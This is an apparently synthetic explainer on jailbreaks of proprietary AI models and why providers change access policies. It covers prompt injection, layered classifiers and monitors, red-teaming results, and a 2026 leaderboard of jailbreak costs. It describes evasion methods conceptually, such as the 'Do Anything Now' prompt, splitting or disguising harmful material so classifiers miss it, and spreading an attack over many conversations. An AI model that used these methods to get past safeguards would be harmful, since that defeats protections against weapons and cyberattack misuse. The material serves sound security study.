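# Jailbreaks in proprietary AI models and why providers revise access policies after they are found

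## What is a jailbreak, and who controls access to a proprietary model?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. As a harmless example, suppose a school gives its pupils a homework tutor built on a commercial chatbot and instructed never to give a finished answer. A pupil asks for the solution to an equation, and the tutor refuses. The pupil then presents the same equation as part of a different sort of task, changing only the wording around it, and the tutor writes out the full solution.

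Companies and researchers mostly use "jailbreak" for getting past the refusals that matter more, such as refusals to help break into a computer network or make a pathogen more dangerous. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's output. Most of the public argument concerns proprietary models, where the company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and everyone else uses the model through its service or a partner's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all sell models this way. A safeguard is anything a company does to keep a model from giving dangerous help, including training it to refuse, automated filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

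A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours and leaves the model's other refusals in place. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many prohibited requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, without being redesigned for each. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone who needs forty answers gets little from a jailbreak that yields one. For this reason, Davies, whose team at the UK government's AI Security Institute attacks the leading companies' models, focuses in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* on methods that repeatedly draw out accurate, harmful information rather than on one-off toxic remarks.

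Sources use jailbreak terms slightly differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, extends "universal" to cover prompts that work across unrelated domains as well as those that work within one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category called the minor jailbreak, which is less severe than a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. Readers therefore learn very little from news that someone has jailbroken a model unless they also know which requests it now answers.

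### Attacks that go by the same name

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which the software developer Willison (2024) has complained about. In a typical prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the provider's restriction.

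Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because both exploit the same weakness. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single run of text and, as David C explains, has no built-in boundary between them. The two attacks can also overlap, since injected text may contain a jailbreak.

A leaked system prompt is less serious than a jailbreak. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before the user's input, like the tutor's rule about finished answers. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of such prompts for certain models. The developer may lose a commercial secret, but a pupil who has read the tutor's rule must still find a way around it.

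Someone who steals a full copy of a proprietary model's weights can run the model on private machines, where the provider can't refuse requests or monitor use. Ordinary queries have not produced such a copy. The research that NIST describes used queries to recover some dimensions and one layer of commercial models, which is far less than a working copy.

### How a request reaches a hosted model

Users of a hosted model don't have direct access to it. An app or program sends their text to servers run by the provider or a cloud partner, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the servers send back an answer. The provider can intervene at several points in this process.

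Access control can start with the account. Before a user sends a prompt, the provider decides who may have an account, which models that account can use, and what proof of identity or employment to require. The provider may know little about its users at this stage. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Many providers then screen requests with a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and blocks what looks harmful. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked a request, the user received a notice and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. If a request passes, the model may still decline it because of its training. If the model answers, a classifier can also check the output, which is useful because a heavily disguised question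 can still produce an obviously dangerous answer.

The last point of control comes after the conversation, when providers review past use for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. One question about a software flaw is ordinary, but if a user asks a long series of them aimed at the same hospital's network, the provider can close the account.

Jailbreaking a well-defended service is harder than getting one model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, because the attacker has to get past several systems at once and then avoid detection.

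Almost none of this exists for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026, according to NIST. People who download such a model need no account and send no requests through the developer's servers. The model comes with its refusal training, but further training can remove it. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards where attackers can alter the weights directly. If testers find a serious problem after release, the developer cannot recall or fix the copies people have already downloaded.

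A provider that hosts its model can tighten a filter for all users within hours, or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, from all users at once.

Hosting a model does not give the provider complete control over it, though. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further, and NIST lists this service as one way attackers can remove a model's refusals. Attacks that researchers develop on open-weight models also sometimes work on hosted ones.

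### Access policy and usage policy

Because a provider controls access to its model, it can set two kinds of rules, which public discussion tends to confuse. An access policy sets out who may use which model or capability, from where and under what checks, while a usage policy sets out what users may do with a model once they have access.

Anthropic's release of June 9, 2026 shows both access policy and usage policy. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small number of trusted partners in a programme named Project Glasswing. That restriction is access policy, and a programme that gives vetted users capabilities blocked for everyone else is called trusted access. The condition that partners use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity is usage policy. A partner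 who used the model to attack a competitor's network would violate that policy even though their access was valid.

Someone who jailbreaks a model to get dangerous help has usually broken the provider's usage policy, and the safeguards have failed to enforce it. The provider can fix the safeguards without changing its usage policy or access policy. It can also change the access policy so that fewer people can try the next technique. Changing the access policy is more contested because it affects many customers who never attempted a jailbreak.

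### The government testers

Much of what the public knows about jailbreaks in proprietary models comes from two government bodies. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August 2026, Sandle, reporting for Reuters, quoted the responsible minister as open to regulation if that arrangement stopped being enough.

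Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a much smaller Commerce Department unit with $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By October the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published tests carry the old name.

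### From pasted prompts to expert work

The first widely known jailbreaks required no skill. In 2023, ChatGPT users shared a block of text nicknamed "Do Anything Now", which anyone could paste in alongside a forbidden question. CNAS counts it as universal in the widest sense because the same text worked for questions about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content.

In an early round of testing, the UK institute tried basic jailbreak techniques on four models, and they worked on all four. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that 90% to 100% of responses were harmful when the researchers made the same attack five times in a row.

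Companies responded with classifiers, bug bounties that paid outsiders for reports, and more red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These measures increased the time specialists need to jailbreak a model. Davies reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. Computer Weekly, drawing on the institute's own account, also reported an increase from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

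Davies calls time a rough metric. The job took seven hours for a team that does little else, so a beginner might need far longer or never succeed. However, the team had broken every model it had tried. Davies credits most of the improvement to companies' deliberate spending on defence. Greater capability contributed less, since more capable models resisted only somewhat better in a public attack competition that the institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI.

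By January 2026, an Anthropic defence system had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without yielding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS, although testers did find narrower ones. In February, UK AISI published a stronger automated method of attack, and in April its testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Jailbreaking the best-defended models now requires expert work, but that work can still take less than a day.

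Over the same years, jailbreaks became more useful to hackers. A jailbreak can release only what a model is able to do, and early models could do little for a hacker. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI found that newer models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from under 10% for earlier ones. By June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

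There was a similar worry about biology. Companies put much of their defensive effort there, which made those defences harder to break. Davies mentions a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other categories of harmful request. A genuine screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile may therefore reveal nothing about its defences against biological misuse.

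Both fields are dual use, meaning that the same help serves defenders and attackers in one, and medicine and weapons in the other. A company checking its own code for security flaws may type the same request as an intruder looking for a way in, and Fable 5's classifiers blocked it from either one.

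## Why can providers not block every jailbreak?

Providers of the best-defended models combine several safeguards, so a request that gets past one may still fail at the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes one such combination in detail. It covers Sol, the most capable of the three models, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In biology, it trains the model separately from its other safeguards so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

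Refusal training alone gave GPT-5.6 Sol weak protection. In its later system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports testing several models against a fixed set of jailbreaks without their outer safeguards. Sol resisted 59% of the attempts to get hacking help but only 5.8% of the attempts to get high-risk biological help. Nearly all the protection against these biology jailbreaks therefore had to come from the outer safeguards.

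One of those layers, the activation classifier, works while the model is writing. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them tend to appear when it is about to produce harmful content. When the classifier detects such a pattern in Sol or Terra, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines the text. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the answer resumes. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

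OpenAI also scans every conversation on all three models with a two-step monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower language model called the "safety reasoner" compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks answers that fall into a high-risk category. This saves money because conversations about other topics, such as recipes or spreadsheets, skip the slower model.

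After a conversation, OpenAI may send an account that crosses a set risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then use stricter filters for that user, cut off advanced biology or cybersecurity help, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account.

Anthropic recently began having Claude assess the safety of its own conversations to find ones worth reviewing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the method, which adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude has already processed the text, so the assessment takes little extra computation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse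 that Anthropic's other methods missed. However, the 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both miss.

A 1% false positive rate would be intolerable in a filter that blocks answers, since it would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. It is easier to accept in a system that only selects conversations for review. Providers can therefore make their later checks more sensitive than the filters that interrupt users.

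OpenAI does not expect these layers to stop every harmful answer. It reasons that a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that having to find a new jailbreak for each one would soon make the attack impractical. It therefore focuses its testing on universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse across exchanges.

### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI reports that its two-step monitor flagged 94.8% of the truly high-risk examples in its biology test set and 80.6% in its cybersecurity test set. The monitor therefore missed about one in 19 in biology and almost one in five in cybersecurity.

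OpenAI built the test from hard cases, including borderline conversations from real use and examples from its own investigations, so the monitor may do better on crude attempts. It may do worse against a skilled attacker who keeps changing a request until something works. Recall also doesn't count false positives, so a monitor that blocked every conversation would have a recall of 100%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

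Anthropic has published more about the design of its filters than most companies have. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. The version it described in 2025 used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that attackers could split up or disguise harmful material so that neither classifier had enough context to recognise it. Disguising material often makes the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The researchers were worried by the large gap between the two attack scores because it suggested that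 attackers could find other disguises that weakened the answers less.

An "exchange classifier" judges each part of an answer together with the request that produced it. Red-teamers found high-risk weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt as with two classifiers that judged requests and answers separately, but it cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds little computation. In the researchers' example, it needs roughly 20,000 times less computation for each piece of text than a small separate language model.

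In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier. The system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier did.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The new design explains only part of that improvement, because the older design refused 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for comparison.

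Red-teamers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the 1,700 hours of red-teaming that CNAS reported, testers found one such weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got answers to all eight questions.

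The result is impressive, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk weaknesses, and the testers found one. The final system may well be stronger, but luck could account for some of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that the bug bounty for an intermediate version also turned up no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the programme later found several with automated tools and considerable effort. The test covered only weapons, so it is weak evidence about hacking, where harmful requests are often harder to tell from ordinary work.

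### No training set covers every wording

A classifier learns from examples to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. It can generalise to wordings that weren't in those examples, but no company can check every possible wording. If a request has 20 words, and there are five plausible options for each word, there are about 95 trillion ways to write it, even without changing the language or the structure.

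More training examples help, but only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open-weight models, using 32 to one million labelled examples. They built the examples in pairs that differed only in the words that made one request harmful and the other harmless. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing banknotes at home and the harmless one is about printing stage money.

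They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks such examples in the wrong order, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 is perfect. As they added examples, the error fell towards a floor and then stopped improving. For one family of models, on the task of recognising false statements, they fitted this formula:

E(N, D) = F(N) + (0.5 − F(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

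N is the size of the model in billions of parameters (its learned numbers), D is the number of labelled examples, and F(N) is the floor. For a model with seven billion parameters, the formula predicts an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 examples and 0.10 with a million. More examples beyond that make almost no difference. A larger model has a lower floor, but halving the floor would take a model about 23 times larger.

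Wu and Wei found the same pattern on six tasks, including spotting harmful requests hidden inside known jailbreaks, although the numbers differed across tasks. Their results show that a provider can't expect to eliminate errors just by collecting more examples. They don't prove that some error must always remain, because they come from a curve fitted to measurements on deliberately difficult examples.

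A classifier with a low average error rate can still let many jailbreaks through, because attackers don't pick requests at random. Someone who finds a wording that the classifier misjudges can keep using it. A classifier that handles 99.9% of a test set correctly may therefore fail every time against one technique.

### Defenders and attackers send the same requests

Even if filters interpreted text more accurately, providers would still face the problem of dual use. If a defender and an intruder send the same text, a filter with no other information must either allow both requests or block both.

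OpenAI restricts cybersecurity work partly by its scale and target. Its policy lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in code under human direction, but prohibits long automated campaigns against other people's live systems. But a model often can't verify who owns a system, and a user can lie about it. In biology, OpenAI's monitor restricts help with problems in experiments on respiratory viruses, though people developing vaccines may need that help as much as people developing weapons.

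Attackers can also split a task into requests that are each acceptable. In its planning for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considers users who spread the steps of an attack over several conversations, accounts and products. Each answer may comply with the rules even though the company would never have approved the combined result.

Information about the user can resolve some of these cases. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real. For vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%. The difference came from how much OpenAI knew about the person asking, not from the model's underlying skill.

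### Blocking more harm blocks more legitimate work

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which blocking begins. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly blocking even a small share of them affects many people. In a hypothetical set of one million requests, 100 are harmful. At one setting, a classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 500 harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5,000. Catching four more harmful requests therefore means blocking 4,500 more harmless ones. Any provider that wants to catch the final few harmful requests faces this kind of choice.

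A provider that uses a safety margin accepts that it will block some harmless requests, and Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a wider margin, a jailbreak has to push a request further past the threshold before it unlocks anything dangerous.

Fixing a jailbreak can also block more harmless requests. When Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging.

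OpenAI's models have shifted in both directions on the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unnecessary refusals in OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, but the share of severe biology requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 95.8% to 94.3%. Astra moved the other way. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place, it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

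Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI applies stricter model refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. This spares other customers some of the disruption, if OpenAI has judged the accounts correctly.

Better technology can make models safer while reducing refusals of harmless requests. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ needed less compute than its predecessors and was harder to break, and it refused fewer requests than the 2025 system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, across requests in general, Astra handles harmful ones more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Outside testers have begun to measure both, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an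 index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But after each improvement, the provider still has to decide where to set the threshold for blocking requests.

### When several layers fail together

When a provider uses several filters, one can catch what another misses, if they miss different requests. Suppose a provider has three filters and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the chance that a harmful request gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

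Now suppose all three filters were trained on similar examples and have the same blind spot. The requests that get past one filter then get past the others, so together they miss close to 10%. If an attacker finds the blind spot, every request written to exploit it gets through.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough check of whether a monitor's misses are independent. In cybersecurity, the monitor caught 74.9% of high-risk examples when checking the prompt and 79.8% when checking the model's answer. If the misses were independent, the two checks together would catch about 95%. The overall figure was 80.6%, barely better than checking the answer alone. In biology, independence would give almost 99%, and OpenAI reported 94.8%. This calculation assumes that all the figures come from the same examples and that "overall" means at least one check raised a flag. If so, the two checks in cybersecurity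 miss mostly the same examples, which is unsurprising because the same system performs both.

Different kinds of safeguard should be less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores from their probe, which works from the model's activations, matched those of a separate text classifier less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone or a pair of text classifiers. OpenAI's decision to train its biology refusals separately from its monitors follows the same logic.

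Providers find it much harder to make layers of safeguards fail independently when an expert is trying to defeat them all at once. GPT-5.6 had refusal training, activation classifiers and a reasoning monitor, but UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing.

### Why one repair does not rule out the next attack

OpenAI used programs to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 by generating attacks, testing them and improving the most successful. The search took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of running a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip.

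To judge the attacks it found, OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may have to use software tools hundreds of times. An attack counted as successful on a task only if the model completed the task and the attack bypassed every safeguard along the way. This test is demanding because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail during a long task or make the model perform too poorly to finish.

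The best attack barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, but this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

That 0% applies to one attack. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) sets out the reasoning formally. A defence is meant to work against every possible attack, so it is only as strong as its result against the most effective one. Its success against any one attack is therefore an upper bound on its strength. If a defence stops one attack 100% of the time and another 60% of the time, its strength is at most 60%, and a third attack could lower the figure again. More testing can reveal that a defence is weaker than it seemed, but it can't show that no weaknesses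 remain unless it covers every possible attack.

OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this reasoning. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced working exploits on the company's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on them, which suggests that the fixes also covered similar attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added protections against those too and continues to test them.

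The same caution applies to Astra's improved refusals. On the fixed collection of jailbreaks, Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk attempts in biology, where Sol had mostly failed, and 91.5% in cybersecurity. Better training has clearly made known techniques much less useful, but results on a fixed collection can't show how well Astra would resist new ones.

Red-teaming can't show that a model is secure, but it is still useful. Each repair removes an attack that someone might have used, and if the easy attacks disappear first, the next person has to work harder. OpenAI says it expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model and wants finding them to take considerable time and effort.

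### Is perfect resistance impossible?

Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Companies benefit if the public believes this, so the claim should be checked against the evidence.

A provider could prevent a model from giving dangerous help by switching it off or making it refuse every request, so the claim that providers can't block every jailbreak is false if taken literally. The serious version of the claim is about models that remain useful, and proving it would require specifying how useful they must be.

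*Mission Impossible* (2024) offers one mathematical argument, in a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". The paper treats a model's response to a request as a spread of probabilities over possible answers, some harmful and some safe. It assumes that an attacker can change the prompt to shift this spread towards the harmful answers by up to a certain amount. Unless the model starts out extremely safe, the attacker can then find a jailbreak with high probability.

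Much of the conclusion depends on that assumption about the attacker. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real attacker can shift a particular model's answers, and good refusal training is meant to reduce that shift. The theorem also covers only what a language model will produce, not whether the answer would get past outside classifiers. A jailbreak that exists in theory may still take many attempts to work. In the paper's framework, an attacker who has a probability p of getting a harmful answer needs about 1/p attempts. If p is one in 10,000, the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts, which gives a provider many opportunities to notice the account.

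*[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), a work in progress, argues that there will always be some language models for which no highly accurate jailbreak classifier exists. The proof starts with the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, assumes that an accurate classifier exists for it, and attaches the classifier to the model. The combination would be better than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the best. But the contradiction follows only if the combination can still be jailbroken, and a good enough classifier would prevent that. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that such models exist, not whether GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 is one of them.

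Honest and dishonest users can send identical requests, and no improvement to a filter will let it tell them apart. This dual-use problem means that some misuse will get through a useful model, though the dishonest user may need only a plausible request and no jailbreak. It doesn't mean that a model must have a universal jailbreak for its most dangerous capabilities, where few legitimate users would ask the same questions.

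The remaining argument that providers can't block every jailbreak rests mainly on experience. Davies's team at UK AISI had broken every model it tried, and Cunningham and colleagues point to a longer record in computer security of attackers getting around defences that once worked. The limits on learned classifiers give some reason to expect this pattern to continue. But testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, and at the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5. Universal jailbreaks for these systems may be very hard to find or may not exist, and testing for a limited time can't show which.

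The claim that providers cannot block every jailbreak becomes an excuse when a provider uses it to defend safeguards that are weak by current standards. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It jailbroke two of them for less than $300 each, while the other two withstood its attacks. Even if every model can be jailbroken, that doesn't explain why some are so much cheaper to jailbreak than others.

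## How easily are today's models bypassed?

Testers mainly measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks in three ways: the share of attacks that work, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and the dollar cost of finding one. A model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Success rates, hours and dollars

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. It is easy to measure, but it depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. In *proprietary problems*, Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2.19% of the single messages and 11.16% of the conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, but all three of Amazon's Nova models were bypassed less often in conversations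 than by single messages.

A model's settings also affect how easily it is bypassed. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell by almost 45 percentage points. Someone using Grok through another company's app may be unable to tell whether that mode is on.

A persistent attacker can have good odds even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attackers are much better than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a public jailbreaking contest from November 2026, in which about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of those attempts, 2.8% worked, but only about a quarter of the people broke any model, so the average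 success rate is a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

The attack success rate also doesn't count false positives. Artificial Analysis accounts for them in its index by averaging results on harmful and harmless requests, with extra weight on refusals.

Davies measures hours of expert work, which, unlike a fixed list of attacks, reflect how a person learns from each failure. But the hours depend on the attacker's skill and tools, so results from different teams can't be compared directly. They also leave out computing, which matters more as attackers automate the search. And if a team attacks a model only once, a lucky early guess can greatly change the result.

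Measuring an attack's cost in dollars accounts for both the number of queries and their price, which makes it easier to judge whether an attacker could afford them. FAR.AI uses this measure in its AI Security Leaderboard. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so its figures leave out the cost of building it.

### FAR.AI's tests of July 2026

For the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 that the software picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

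They tested these on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were openly harmful. The other half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions and disagreed more often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial work.

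The researchers eliminated weak combinations early because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. They first tested each combination on eight requests in each domain. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tested it on 24 more there, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

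| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to either model, so someone who did might find more.

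The researchers ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, which usually make a model harder to jailbreak. Customers who choose a faster setting may have less protection than these results suggest.

Even the weaker models resisted jailbreaks better in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks produced ten in the earlier Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 matched or did worse than Grok 4.3.

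### How far to trust the prices

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average: the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the figure at $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding and confirming a single one:

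cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

In this estimate, the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and spends about 100 queries confirming any that look promising. The estimate rises if the successful jailbreaks are all variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

By this method, a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 instead of $24. An attacker who skips the quick test and fully checks every candidate would pay $954. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, even when the researchers varied their assumptions widely, so the ranking is much more reliable than any of the prices.

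The automated grading was also imperfect. Three checks tested whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Measured against human judgements of 600 answers, the checks counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the checks miss successes evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal, so FAR.AI probably undercounted the jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because the human reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no successful jailbreak.

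### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI also used its collection of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

The standard requires only the protection that other companies already provide. To meet it, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering both requests and answers, and training the model not to let users override its safety instructions. They also advise companies to test combinations of attacks, since a model may resist two techniques separately but fail when they are used together.

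The standard leaves out many kinds of attack, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. If a model fails the standard, it lacks defences that its competitors have already described publicly. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, so catching up may take time.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping people from using AI to cause mass harm, but is now relatively optimistic. This is partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safeguards perform well against weapons-related requests. His optimism depends on careful deployment, and attackers can still try another model if one refuses.

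### What zero finds in 1,000 attempts shows

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common jailbreaks are. Let p be the share of FAR.AI's possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 random picks all miss is:

(1 − p)^1000

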